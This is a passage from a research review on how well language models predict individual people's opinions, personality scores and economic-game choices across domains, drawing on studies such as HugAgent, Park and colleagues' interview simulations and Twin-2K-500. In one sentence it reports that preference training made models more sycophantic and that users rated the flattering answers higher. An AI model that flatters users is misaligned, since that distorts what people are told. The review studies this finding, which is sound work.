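The benefit of training carried over to the new domain. The odds of choosing the model with a personal part were 1.47 times those of choosing the unmodified model in the familiar conversations, and about 1.44 times in conversations about wellbeing. For the model trained only on pooled ratings, the figures were 1.35 and about 1.19. Neither decrease between domains was statistically significant.

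Most of this benefit, however, did not come from personalization. After full conversations, participants ranked the model with a personal part above the pooled one about 51 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They rated it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, a small but significant difference. The personal benefit in the familiar domains was so small that the share of it retained in new domains would be too unstable to interpret. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned to their old topics, for which the pooled model had already learned suitable answers.

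The wellbeing test was also not a strict topic holdout, because PRISM's values conversations could include family and relationships. The study had no other-person control.

A general preference for longer and more flattering answers probably accounts for some of the transfer. The two trained models wrote longer first answers than the unmodified one, and each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. The model with a personal part kept some of its advantage over the unmodified model when length was adjusted for. Training also made the models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher.

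## Opinions on health care, surveillance and zoning: from one policy to another

Unlike PRISM-X, HugAgent fixed the topics in advance. Li and colleagues interviewed people about universal health care, public surveillance cameras and upzoning (allowing larger apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses). They gave a language model a person's interview on one topic and had it predict that person's answers on another.

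### The interviews and the two tasks

Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A questionnaire asked about their age, income, housing and similar facts, how strongly they supported a policy (from 1 to 10), and how much reasons such as privacy or fairness influenced their opinion (from 1 to 5). It then described hypothetical developments, such as rents falling by 10 to 15 percent after upzoning or the authorities keeping camera footage for only 48 hours, and asked for new ratings.

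A chatbot then interviewed them by text or voice. It opened with a broad question about the policy and kept track of the concepts they mentioned, such as safety or rent. Once it had at least three important concepts, it asked how these were connected, for instance whether crime rates made the person more or less supportive of upzoning.

Li and colleagues excluded participants who repeated themselves, gave very little detail or mentioned fewer than five distinct concepts, which left 54. The remaining participants may have more connected opinions than most people, which should make transfer easier.

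One task is to infer a person's current views. Each of its 356 questions asks whether the person thinks one thing has a positive or negative effect on another, such as the effect of more reliable technology on support for cameras. The correct answer comes from the person's interview. With same-topic evidence, the model receives other exchanges from that interview but not the one containing the answer.

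The other task is to predict shifts, the ratings people gave after a hypothetical development. It has 1,386 items, most of them ratings of reasons. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. This is lenient, since a constant guess of 3 on the five-point scale is correct whenever the person answered 2, 3 or 4. When exact matches were required, GPT-4o's score with same-topic evidence fell from 63 to 25 percent.

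### How much carried over

The first four rows of this table give the percentage of correct predictions by GPT-4o.

| Evidence or comparison | Current views | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.49 | 39.83 |
| Same person, same topic | 74.66 | 63.11 |
| Same person, other topic | 58.56 | 44.64 |
| Other person, same topic | 54.45 | 39.30 |
| Majority answer | 65.77 | 58.18 |
| Random guess | 51.89 | 43.12 |
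| Retest ceiling (13 people, two weeks later) | 84.84 | 85.66 |

For current views, the retained share is (58.56 − 58.49) / (74.66 − 58.49), or about 0.4 percent. For shifts, it is (44.64 − 39.83) / (63.11 − 39.83), or about 21 percent. But GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on shifts with only demographics, and other-topic evidence raised its score to just 1.5 points above random.

With evidence from other topics, GPT-4o scored below the majority answer on both tasks, by 7 points on current views and 14 on shifts. Assuming that Ruth agrees with most people would therefore predict her opinions on zoning better than giving GPT-4o her interview about health care. For shifts, however, the result depends on the measure. The majority answer was often close enough to count as correct, but its average error was 2.54 points, compared with 1.62 for GPT-4o with evidence from other topics.

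Same-topic evidence did beat the majority answer. It closed 47 percent of the gap between that baseline and the retest ceiling for current views, and 18 percent for shifts. These percentages are approximate because the retest was small.

The average for current views hides large differences between topics. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The next table gives the retained share for each pair of topics they tested.

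| Interview topic → topic predicted | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance → zoning | 49% | 36% |
| Zoning → health care | −28% | 30% |
| Health care → surveillance | −82% | −31% |

Both models predicted views on zoning fairly well from surveillance interviews, and both did worse at predicting views on surveillance after reading an interview about health care. Qwen's overall retained share was higher for current views (18 percent) than for shifts (4 percent), while GPT-4o's was higher for shifts. No single figure therefore describes how well opinions transfer between policies.

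The sample is also small, with 54 participants. When Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled them, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's same-topic score on current views was 69.0 to 80.3 percent. Scores for single topics are even less certain. Li and colleagues ran the topic swap only on the two models from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did better than those models on shifts with same-topic evidence (68.61 percent).

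### Matching statements or modelling the person

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match statements within a topic and do not form a picture of the person that holds on other topics. In the other-person control, GPT-4o received a different person's interview about the same policy, and its score fell by 20 points on current views and 24 on shifts, which shows that the models were not just learning about the topic. Yet most or all of the benefit of a person's own interview disappeared when the topic changed. A model that searched the interview for a relevant statement and repeated it would produce both results.

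In the task for current views, a hidden answer is easy to infer from the rest of the interview. In an example interview about zoning, the participant brings up crime or safety in 13 of 27 answers, so hiding one leaves 12 others that reveal the participant's view. Qwen scored 75.46 percent with only five exchanges, chosen because their wording resembled the question, and 77.17 percent with the whole interview. The instructions for selecting questions also favored those that depended on the interview, which probably increased the benefit of same-topic evidence.

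Qwen's results fit this explanation especially well. It scored higher with a stranger's interview on the right topic than with the person's own interview on the wrong one, at 60.44 versus 55.76 percent on current views and 38.16 versus 33.13 percent on shifts. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern on both tasks. It may have learned a little about the person, or a stranger's opinions on the right topic may simply have misled it. A control with a stranger's interview on the wrong topic would help settle this. If that interview also raised GPT-4o's score on shifts by five points, the gain would have nothing to do with the person. The model might just have learned how people talk about policies and rate their reasons.

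A model that was learning about the person should also become more accurate as it reads more of the interview. For current views, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the full interview than with five exchanges, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For shifts, accuracy stayed within one point at every length. In 43 percent of participant-topic combinations, accuracy on shifts was identical at all lengths, and the full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 participants on each topic.

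Most of the useful evidence seems to come early in the interview. In a test with 23 people's interviews about surveillance, removing the first seven exchanges lowered accuracy considerably, while replacing everything after them with questions and answers about the weather did not. This is probably because the chatbot first asks where people stand and why, then pursues details. By the twenty-first exchange of the example interview, it was asking whether small changes in "Negative Effect" would alter support for upzoning. These interviews each covered a single policy, unlike the two-hour interviews in the next section, so the result does not mean that longer interviews are useless in general.

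The models also tended to predict no change. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a rating would change in 49 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for people's own retest. When it predicted a change and one did occur, it got the direction right 89 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that belief changes in language models differ from those in people.

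### Four people whose opinions did transfer

In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that transfer between policies should be possible because people have stable values. They tested GPT-4o five times on each of four participants and report that every time it did best with evidence from the same topic, second best with evidence from another topic, and worst with no interview. The table gives the average percentage correct.

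| Participant | Views: same topic | Views: other topic | Views: no interview | Shifts: same topic | Shifts: other topic | Shifts: no interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 56 | 33 | 92 | 55 | 8 |
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 31 | 92 | 84 | 39 |
| 3 | 67 | 67 | 47 | 64 | 29 | 19 |
| 4 | 57 | 51 | 31 | 42 | 30 | 30 |

The order is less strict than claimed. Same-topic and other-topic evidence worked equally well for two people's current views, and other-topic evidence did not help with the fourth person's shifts. Even so, the average retained share was about 76 percent for current views and 52 percent for shifts, far higher than in the full sample.

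Li and colleagues call these four people representative, but their views were unusually hard to predict from demographics. Without an interview, GPT-4o correctly predicted only 36 percent of their current views, compared with 58 percent for all participants. Their demographics seem to have misled the model, so almost any evidence of their real opinions would have helped. Repeating each test five times shows that the model's answers are stable, but the sample is still only four people.

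The appendix also describes a participant who opposed upzoning for fear of crime, supported cameras because they might prevent crime, and objected to redistribution in both housing and health care. These connections are plausible but easier to find when all three interviews are available. The participant also wanted the government to do as little as possible, which could have suggested opposition to cameras. A model with only the zoning interview would have had to infer that fear of crime mattered more to this person than distrust of government.

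### How loosely people's opinions are connected

Poor transfer might also accurately reflect how people think. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most voters hold a loose mixture of liberal and conservative opinions. He used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) cites an estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of the American public hold opinions constrained in this sense.

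Coppock and Green also tested whether changing someone's mind on one issue changes their opinions on related issues. It mostly did not, even among people whose opinions seemed consistent. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* later corrected nine misstatements, but the conclusion stood, and the average effect on related opinions was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each and argue that a map of how attitudes are connected can show where such changes will spread. A change of opinion may therefore spread to some related issues but not others.

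Opinions on zoning are likely to be hard to predict from opinions on other policies. *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology* (Marble and Nall, 2021) found that support for helping people with housing costs, such as through aid to renters, followed ideology, while support for allowing more construction did not. On construction, liberal homeowners were closer to conservative homeowners than to liberal renters. *Liberals and Housing* (Manville, 2021) found that homeowners in California were more opposed to new housing of all kinds, but owning a home had little influence on opinions about other policies.

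Someone who supports universal health care may well support aid to renters too, but their willingness to accept an apartment block on their street probably depends more on whether they own their home. HugAgent's demographic information already included home ownership, so an interview about health care might have done little to help predict opinions on zoning.

People can also give consistent answers to each question without their answer to one predicting their answer to another. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed 2,058 people who answered the same questions twice. About 55 percent of the variation in their answers was stable but specific to the combination of person and question. Response habits alone would not explain this variation. Some of it could still be common to related questions, so the finding does not rule out transfer.

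### Separating the models' faults from people's inconsistency

Weak correlations between opinions can explain why evidence from another topic fails to improve predictions, but not why it makes them worse. Suppose 70 percent of people support universal health care, 70 percent support surveillance cameras, and the two opinions have a correlation of 0.20. Then 76 percent of those who support universal health care also support cameras, as do 56 percent of those who oppose it. Since most people in both groups support cameras, an ideal predictor would guess support for everyone and be right 70 percent of the time, with or without data on their health care opinions.

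GPT-4o instead fell from 66 to 59 percent on surveillance when it received the health care interviews. Unless this drop was due to chance, the model made inferences that the interviews did not support. Barrie and Cerina (2026) suggest a possible reason in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, and found that simulated people's opinions were much more tightly connected than real people's. A model with this bias might assume that someone who opposes government health care also opposes government cameras. However, Barrie and Cerina described the simulated people only by their demographics, and interviews might reduce the bias.

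In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two explanations. They used 564 Americans' ratings of 64 controversial statements to sort the statements into nine clusters. People's answers tended to correlate within a cluster but were largely unrelated across clusters. The model then received a person's demographics and their answer to one statement, and predicted their answers to others on a six-point scale.

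GPT-4o mini's average error was 1.33 points when it was given only demographics. Adding an answer from the same cluster reduced the error to 1.16, while adding one from another cluster left it almost unchanged at 1.35. Even a perfect predictor would have gained little from another cluster, because people's opinions in different clusters are only weakly related, so this lack of transfer isn't a flaw in the model. But Llama 3.1's error rose from 1.91 to 2.16 with an answer from another cluster, and the model could have avoided this increase by ignoring the irrelevant answer.

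This design does not fully rule out topic matching, because many clusters also shared a subject, such as ghosts or psychics. In one cluster of politically divisive statements on more varied subjects, a known answer reduced GPT-4o mini's error only from 1.19 to 1.15. The demographics included political leaning, which may already have supplied most of the useful information.

A more decisive experiment would survey several thousand people about many policies. Researchers would fit a simple statistical model to some of these people's answers, using those on one policy to predict those on another. They would then test this model and a language model on the remaining people, giving both the same evidence. If only the statistical model predicted answers better than demographics did, the language model would be missing real connections. If neither did, the answers would probably contain little that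 could transfer. The test should also measure how well each model ranks people, because accuracy can hide weak connections.

Researchers could also choose questions that show whether a model is matching topics or modelling the person. Some pairs of questions should have different subjects but strongly correlated answers, and others should have similar subjects but weakly correlated answers. A model that matches statements by topic would do better when the subjects are similar, while one that captures how people's opinions fit together would do better when the answers are correlated. This experiment would need more than HugAgent's 54 participants, and interviews as well as ratings, because people's stated reasons may contain clues that a rating from 1 to 10 does not.

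## Interviews and questionnaires: from what people say to what they do with money

HugAgent's interviews each covered a single policy. Park and colleagues used much longer interviews about people's whole lives, and tested whether these interviews helped a model predict answers to a social survey, scores on a personality questionnaire, and choices in games played for real money. The interviews helped with the survey and the questionnaire but not with the games.

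### Two hours of conversation

A recruitment firm found 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions and about 80 follow-ups of its own. Participants said about 6,500 words on average. The script came from the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States. Park and colleagues wanted questions written by other researchers so that they could not tailor the interview to their own tests. The script first asks for the person's life story, then covers family, work, health, politics, religion, debts and hopes for the future.

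They then answered the General Social Survey, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played the games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which gives a retest ceiling for each task.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same questions in each participant's place. It received one of five kinds of evidence: demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a short self-description, the person's other questionnaire answers, the interview transcript, or both the transcript and those answers.

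Some interview questions were almost the same as survey questions. Both asked, for example, whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. A model could get these right by copying the interview answer, so Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, a total of 54,694 pairs. A language model flagged likely duplicates, and the researchers checked them and identified 24 survey questions to remove. They found two more by reviewing doubtful pairs themselves, and an independent coder who checked 500 pairs found another. Removing these 27 questions left 150. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy from interviews by three percentage points.

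When the evidence included questionnaire answers, Park and colleagues withheld the answer the model had to predict. For personality questions, they withheld every item on the same trait.

| Evidence or comparison | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Majority answer | 59.3% |
| Self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other questionnaire answers | 69.3% |
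| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and questionnaire answers | 72.8% |
| Retest ceiling | 79.5% |

Interviews closed (69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 47 percent, of the gap between demographics and the retest ceiling. The 35 percent calculated earlier for interviews used older figures from the same study. Interviews and questionnaires together closed 65 percent. Using the majority answer as the baseline instead of demographics gives nearly the same results, because demographics beat it by only about one point.

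The table also gives a rough retained share. If the other questionnaire answers count as same-domain evidence and the interview counts as evidence from another setting, this share is (69.4 − 60.4) / (69.3 − 60.4), or about 100 percent. The interview was therefore about as useful as other answers to the same survey. But this is mostly transfer between formats, since the interview and the survey cover many of the same subjects.

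Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 interview transcripts for answers to the 150 remaining questions. The transcripts contained the answer in 10.5 percent of cases and contained or implied it in 41.4 percent. For instance, if someone has lived on disability payments for years, the transcript implies that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. The share of answers contained or implied was much higher for facts and behaviour (70 percent) than for political attitudes and votes (26 percent). Where the transcript neither contained nor clearly implied the answer, predictions based on interviews were still about five points better than those based on demographics. This is the study's best evidence that the model learned something about people beyond the topics they had discussed, although the same model decided what counted as implied.

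The evidence closest to the question was usually the most useful. Interviews were better than questionnaires at predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, but worse at predicting attitudes. Interview length mattered less. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent, which preserved about three-quarters of the improvement over demographics.

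### Personality scores

The personality questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.73 when predictions were based on demographics, 0.83 when based on interviews, and 0.86 when based on both interviews and questionnaire answers. The retest correlation was 0.95, so using interviews and questionnaire answers together closed 59 percent of the gap between the demographic predictions and the retest.

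These correlations look high partly because Park and colleagues calculated them within each person, across the five traits. The average error is more informative. On the five-point scale, predictions from demographics were off by an average of 0.65 points, no better than predicting the average score for everyone. The combined evidence reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30.

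The interviews helped most with neuroticism, reducing the error from 0.76 to 0.62. The script includes direct questions about stress, worry and depression, and the transcripts contained or implied answers to 84 percent of the neuroticism items. For openness, the figure was 29 percent, and the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.51. Participants were asked to describe themselves, which makes the task easier than inferring personality from ordinary writing.

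### Five games for real money

Economists use simple games to study generosity, trust and cooperation. Participants made five choices, each involving other people in the study:

| Game | Choice | What earns the player most |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $5 to give to another person | Giving nothing |
| Trust game, sender | How much of $3 to send to someone who receives triple the amount and may return some | Depends on how much the other person returns |
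| Trust game, returner | How much of the tripled money to return | Returning nothing |
| Public goods game | How much of $4 to put into a pot, which the researchers double and divide equally among four players | Contributing nothing, since each dollar brings back only 50 cents |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect: $6 each if both cooperate, $4 each if both defect, $8 for a lone defector and $2 for the other player | Defecting |

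Participants knew that one of the games would determine their bonus, but not which one. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Questionnaire answers | 0.29 |
| Interview and questionnaire answers | 0.29 |
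| Retest ceiling | 0.21 |

None of the simulations clearly beat the average choice, and the richest evidence did slightly worse than demographics. Its error was 0.287, compared with 0.274 for demographics, so it widened the gap by about 20 percent. The differences in error between the five kinds of evidence were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the interviews and questionnaires did not help. They may even have done some harm, since the correlation within each person between predicted and actual choices across the games fell from 0.56 with demographics to 0.45 with the combined evidence, a statistically significant decrease.

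The first version of the study, from 2024, used GPT-4o and became known for predicting survey answers 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own. In the games, interviews seemed to help GPT-4o a little, reducing its error from 0.304 with demographics to 0.284. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same error with interviews (0.285) but an error of only 0.274 with demographics, so part of the earlier benefit seems to have come from a weak baseline.

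### Why the interviews did not help

People's choices in the games were fairly noisy, which left little room to improve on predicting the average. When people retook the personality questionnaire after two weeks, their answers differed from their first ones by less than half the error from predicting the average (0.30 against 0.65). In the games, the retest error was only a quarter lower than the error from predicting the average (0.21 against 0.28).

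The real room for improvement may be even smaller, because a single guess other than the average can have a lower absolute error. Suppose 65 percent of people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (scored as 1) and the rest defect (scored as 0). Predicting the average of 0.65 for everyone gives an average error of 0.455, while predicting cooperation for everyone gives 0.35.

This may explain the results of the models that Park and colleagues trained on the games. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' data, including their choices in the same games. Its error was 0.24 with interviews and questionnaires and 0.25 with demographics alone, but it reached these scores by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Predicting a single well-chosen value for everyone may therefore give an error close to 0.24, which would leave a gap of only about 0.03 to the retest ceiling.

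Park and colleagues blame the failure on "hyper-rationality", the tendency of language models to predict that people will maximize their earnings. On their index of this bias, the simulations scored 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with the combined evidence, compared with 0.013 for the participants themselves. The bias can explain why the simulations were no better than the average choice, but not why interviews added nothing to demographics, since it was about equally strong with and without them. After fine-tuning, the model instead predicted too much generosity, but it still failed to distinguish between people.

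A simpler explanation is that the interviews contained almost no usable information about the games. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5 percent of cases, and in 1 percent for the prisoner's dilemma. Another model might find clues that this one missed, but the fine-tuned model could have learned such clues from other participants, and it gained only 0.01 from the interviews and questionnaires. The same model could use this evidence when it was relevant. On the social survey, it scored 75.2 percent with interviews and questionnaires, compared with 62.2 percent with demographics.

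The result also agrees with research on risk by Frey and colleagues, in which people's self-reported attitudes correlated at only 0.06 with their behaviour in tasks. Someone may sincerely value generosity and still keep the $5 when the other player is an anonymous stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

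Interviews therefore seem to have failed to improve on demographics mainly because they lacked relevant information, while noise limited how much any evidence could have helped. A useful test would be to give the model a person's choices in four of the games and have it predict the fifth. Accurate predictions would suggest that the problem was the interviews, while poor ones might mean that the choices are too inconsistent or that the model can't make use of them. The test would also provide the same-domain score needed to calculate a retained share. Park and colleagues similarly propose asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others. That might well improve the predictions, but the evidence would be much closer to the target task than a life story.

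### Five hundred questions and some classic experiments

Questionnaires can include more direct questions about money. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans to build "digital twins", simulations of particular real people. Over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours, participants answered 500 questions on their personality, reasoning ability, finances and demographics. They also played versions of the dictator and trust games, so the data for each twin included direct evidence of how that person divided money.

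The target tasks were 16 experiments on judgement and decision-making, most of them classics, and a study in which participants decided whether to buy 40 products at various prices. The twins' input excluded participants' answers to these tasks. Participants repeated the tasks two weeks after the third session.

Toubia and colleagues scored each prediction as

Accuracy = 1 − |prediction − real answer| / range of the scale

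For yes-or-no questions, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, reached 71.72 percent accuracy, compared with 81.72 percent for the participants' own retest. Toubia and colleagues report this as 87.67 percent of the retest accuracy.

However, random guessing scored 59.17 percent, which is 72 percent of the retest accuracy. The twins' accuracy of 71.72 percent was 56 percent of the way from random guessing to the retest accuracy of 81.72 percent. The 56 percent does not measure how much the personal information contributed, because the comparison did not include a model given no information about the person or one given only demographics.

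In several tasks, the twins barely differed from one another. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of the people it affects and a vaccine that kills 5 percent. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. In a choice between two lotteries, participants were divided but every twin took the safer one, so any accuracy on that question came from the model's general predictions, not from the person's 500 answers.

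### The same twins in new experiments

Peng and colleagues supplied the missing baselines by inviting the same participants to 19 new studies. Of the original group, 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, attitudes to hiring by algorithm, and the likelihood of applying for a job.

In the first section, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, a model with no personal information 0.734, and the twins 0.748. The model with no personal information therefore achieved 88 percent of the twins' improvement over random answers. The twins beat random answers by a similar margin on the earlier tasks, so much of their success there may also have depended little on information about the individual.

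The twins' correlation of 0.197 across people means that their answers accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Part of that correlation arose because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. A model given only the version each person saw reached a correlation of 0.080.

High accuracy and low correlation can easily occur together. Suppose four people rate their interest in a job from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings:

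| | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Sam | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Same guess for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.92 | Undefined |
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Model A's predictions are always within one point, but they don't show who is more interested than whom. Model B ranks everyone correctly, yet random guesses would be slightly more accurate on average, at 0.68. The constant guess is the most accurate, but it contains no information about any of the four people.

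Correlation is therefore the better test of whether a model has learned something that distinguishes people. But it isn't enough for an assistant that serves only Ruth. If that assistant worked like Model B, it would underestimate her interest by two points and might not show her the job.

### Limits of the model and limits of the evidence

A weak correlation could mean that the model made poor use of the questionnaires or that they contained little useful information. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model, XGBoost, on other participants' answers to each new question. This is close to the experiment proposed above for policy opinions, in which a statistical model and a language model receive the same evidence.

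Even when trained on 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, which means it explained at most about 8 percent of the variation between people. The twins did as well as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, although they were given nobody's answers to the new questions. The language model therefore missed some of the available information, but the questionnaires themselves seem to have limited the predictions more.

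Inconsistent answers probably account for some of the rest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which also tests twins on the Twin-2K-500 data, points out that noise in people's answers limits how closely any twin can match them. It adds that the results of one method of building twins are not an upper limit for other methods.

The twins' answers also varied too little, with less variation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 25 percent of the scale from its human counterpart's, but by 13 percent from that of a model given only the person's demographics. Although each twin was given hundreds of the person's answers, it answered more like a typical member of that person's demographic group than like the person.

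Park and colleagues found less of this problem on the social survey. With demographics alone, their simulations agreed with a simulation given no personal information more often (75 percent of the time) than with the person (61 percent). With interviews and questionnaires, they agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with the uninformed simulation (64 percent). The two studies used different models and target tasks, but the difference fits the transcript finding that rich evidence made simulations more individual when it was relevant to the questions.

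Well-known experiments can make digital twins look better than they are. People often stick with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found a strong default effect among the twins in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one, and the model may have learned the published result during training. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* could not rule out the same problem for the classic tasks in Twin-2K-500, so the new studies are a better test of transfer.

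### Twins from an ordinary household survey

Toubia and colleagues designed their questionnaires for building twins. *Synthetic Personalities* instead used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. It took 949 questions from the 2023 data and held out 183 of them. Three open-weight models then predicted 500 people's held-out answers from their demographics and up to 728 of their other answers.

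The predictions were much better than in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. The highest accuracy was 78.8 percent, from Google's Gemma 4, and the highest correlation across people was 0.590, from Alibaba's Qwen 3. In one set-up with Qwen 3, the comparison was:

| Evidence | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 to 66% | 0 |
| 38 demographic facts | 70.6% | 0.265 |
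| Demographics and 728 other answers | 76.2% | 0.504 |

The additional answers helped most on questions that were hard for the model without personal information, raising accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 on the easiest questions. On most of the hard questions, the person's answer differed from the most common one.

When all the answers were available, every model was more accurate with the original questions and responses than with a written summary, by as much as 9.8 points. The summaries lost detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six options for how well a statement about getting annoyed described her, but her summary included only that she did not get annoyed. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary worked about as well as the full answers, perhaps because their summaries included scores and percentiles.

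*Synthetic Personalities* suggests that its correlations were higher because the panel contains more information about how people differ. But the target questions were also much closer to the evidence. The researchers split the questions at random into evidence and targets, so both covered the same ten subjects, such as work, housing, health and migration. They had removed near-duplicates, but many facts about a household were still related. For example, a model given the fact that someone rents their home could infer that they don't have a mortgage on it.

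Most of the held-out questions were also not about preferences. Only seven (3.8 percent) concerned attitudes, values or personality, while 22.4 percent concerned migration and integration and 16.4 percent concerned housing, household equipment and services. The study shows that a model can fill in missing parts of a person's record but provides little evidence about what that person would choose in an unfamiliar situation.

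The panel would suit a stricter test. Researchers could have a model predict answers to health questions using only questions from the other nine subjects, then repeat the test with the same number of input questions, including some about health. Using the same 500 people and the same target questions in both versions would give a valid retained share. Researchers could do this for each subject in turn, and separately for the few attitude questions, since facts about a household may transfer much better than preferences do.

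## Personality traits as the link between text and choice

The models in the household-survey study did well largely because the evidence and the target questions covered the same subjects. When the subjects differ, personality is an obvious candidate for connecting them. A system could infer a stable trait from a user's text and use it to predict choices in unrelated domains. Suppose Ruth's emails and reviews show that she is introverted, and introverts tend to prefer quiet holidays. The system could then recommend a cabin over a beach resort even though she never wrote about travel. This approach requires traits to be consistent across situations, which psychologists have disputed since Mischel.

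Most of this research uses the Big Five traits, which psychologists identified by collecting the words people use to describe one another. They used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which descriptions tend to go together, and five groups kept recurring.

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Low scorers tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, drawn to novelty | Conventional, fond of routine |
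| Conscientiousness | Organized, disciplined | Spontaneous, careless |
| Extraversion | Talkative, energetic | Reserved, quiet |
| Agreeableness | Trusting, cooperative | Critical, competitive |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | Calm under stress |

Each trait is a scale, and most people score somewhere in the middle. A Big Five profile is therefore five numbers. They aren't tied to any particular domain, and a user could read and correct them.

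### Multiplying two correlations

If the trait is the only connection between text and choice, the two correlations multiply:

r(text, choice) = r(text, trait) × r(trait, choice)

Suppose estimates of extraversion based on people's emails correlate at 0.4 with their actual extraversion, which correlates at 0.3 with how lively a holiday they choose. The estimates then correlate with holiday choice at only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If Omar's estimated extraversion is higher than Ruth's, he will choose the livelier holiday about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

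The true figure could be somewhat higher than 0.12. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, which lowers both correlations. If their reliability is 0.8, the corrected figure is 0.12 / 0.8, or 0.15. Several traits may also influence the same choice. Five unrelated traits contributing 0.12 each would give a combined correlation of about 0.27, although few choices are likely to depend equally on all five. Text can also predict a choice through its topics alone. For example, someone who often writes emails about sailing may be more likely to choose a sailing holiday.

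Published average correlations for predicting traits from text are lower than 0.4. *Digital data and personality* (2024) combined 42 studies in which computers predicted Big Five scores from many kinds of digital data, and found an average correlation of 0.30 with people's own questionnaire scores. For written language alone, Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, found average correlations from 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.30 for openness.

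Early tests of language models gave similar results. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024), the trait scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. The models' combined estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the trait. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, so measurement noise probably lowered these correlations. Estimates from one year's posts correlated with those from the next at 0.44 to 0.60, so the models detected something fairly stable about each person, though it only partly matched how people saw themselves.

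Text may reveal more about how others see a person than about how that person sees themselves. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined studies of 85,724 people. The kinds of words people used explained 5.1 percent of the variation in how they rated their own personalities, but 38.5 percent of the variation in how observers rated them.

The correlation between a trait and a choice depends heavily on the trait and the choice. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital data and traits, and describe this as the usual upper limit for links between behaviour and personality. Many links are much weaker, including those Frey and colleagues found between attitudes to risk and risky behaviour (last two rows of the table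 below). A meta-analysis, *How big five personality traits influence information sharing on social media*, was inconclusive about whether openness affects information sharing.

| Figures used | Text to trait | Trait to choice | Text to choice | Pairs of people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
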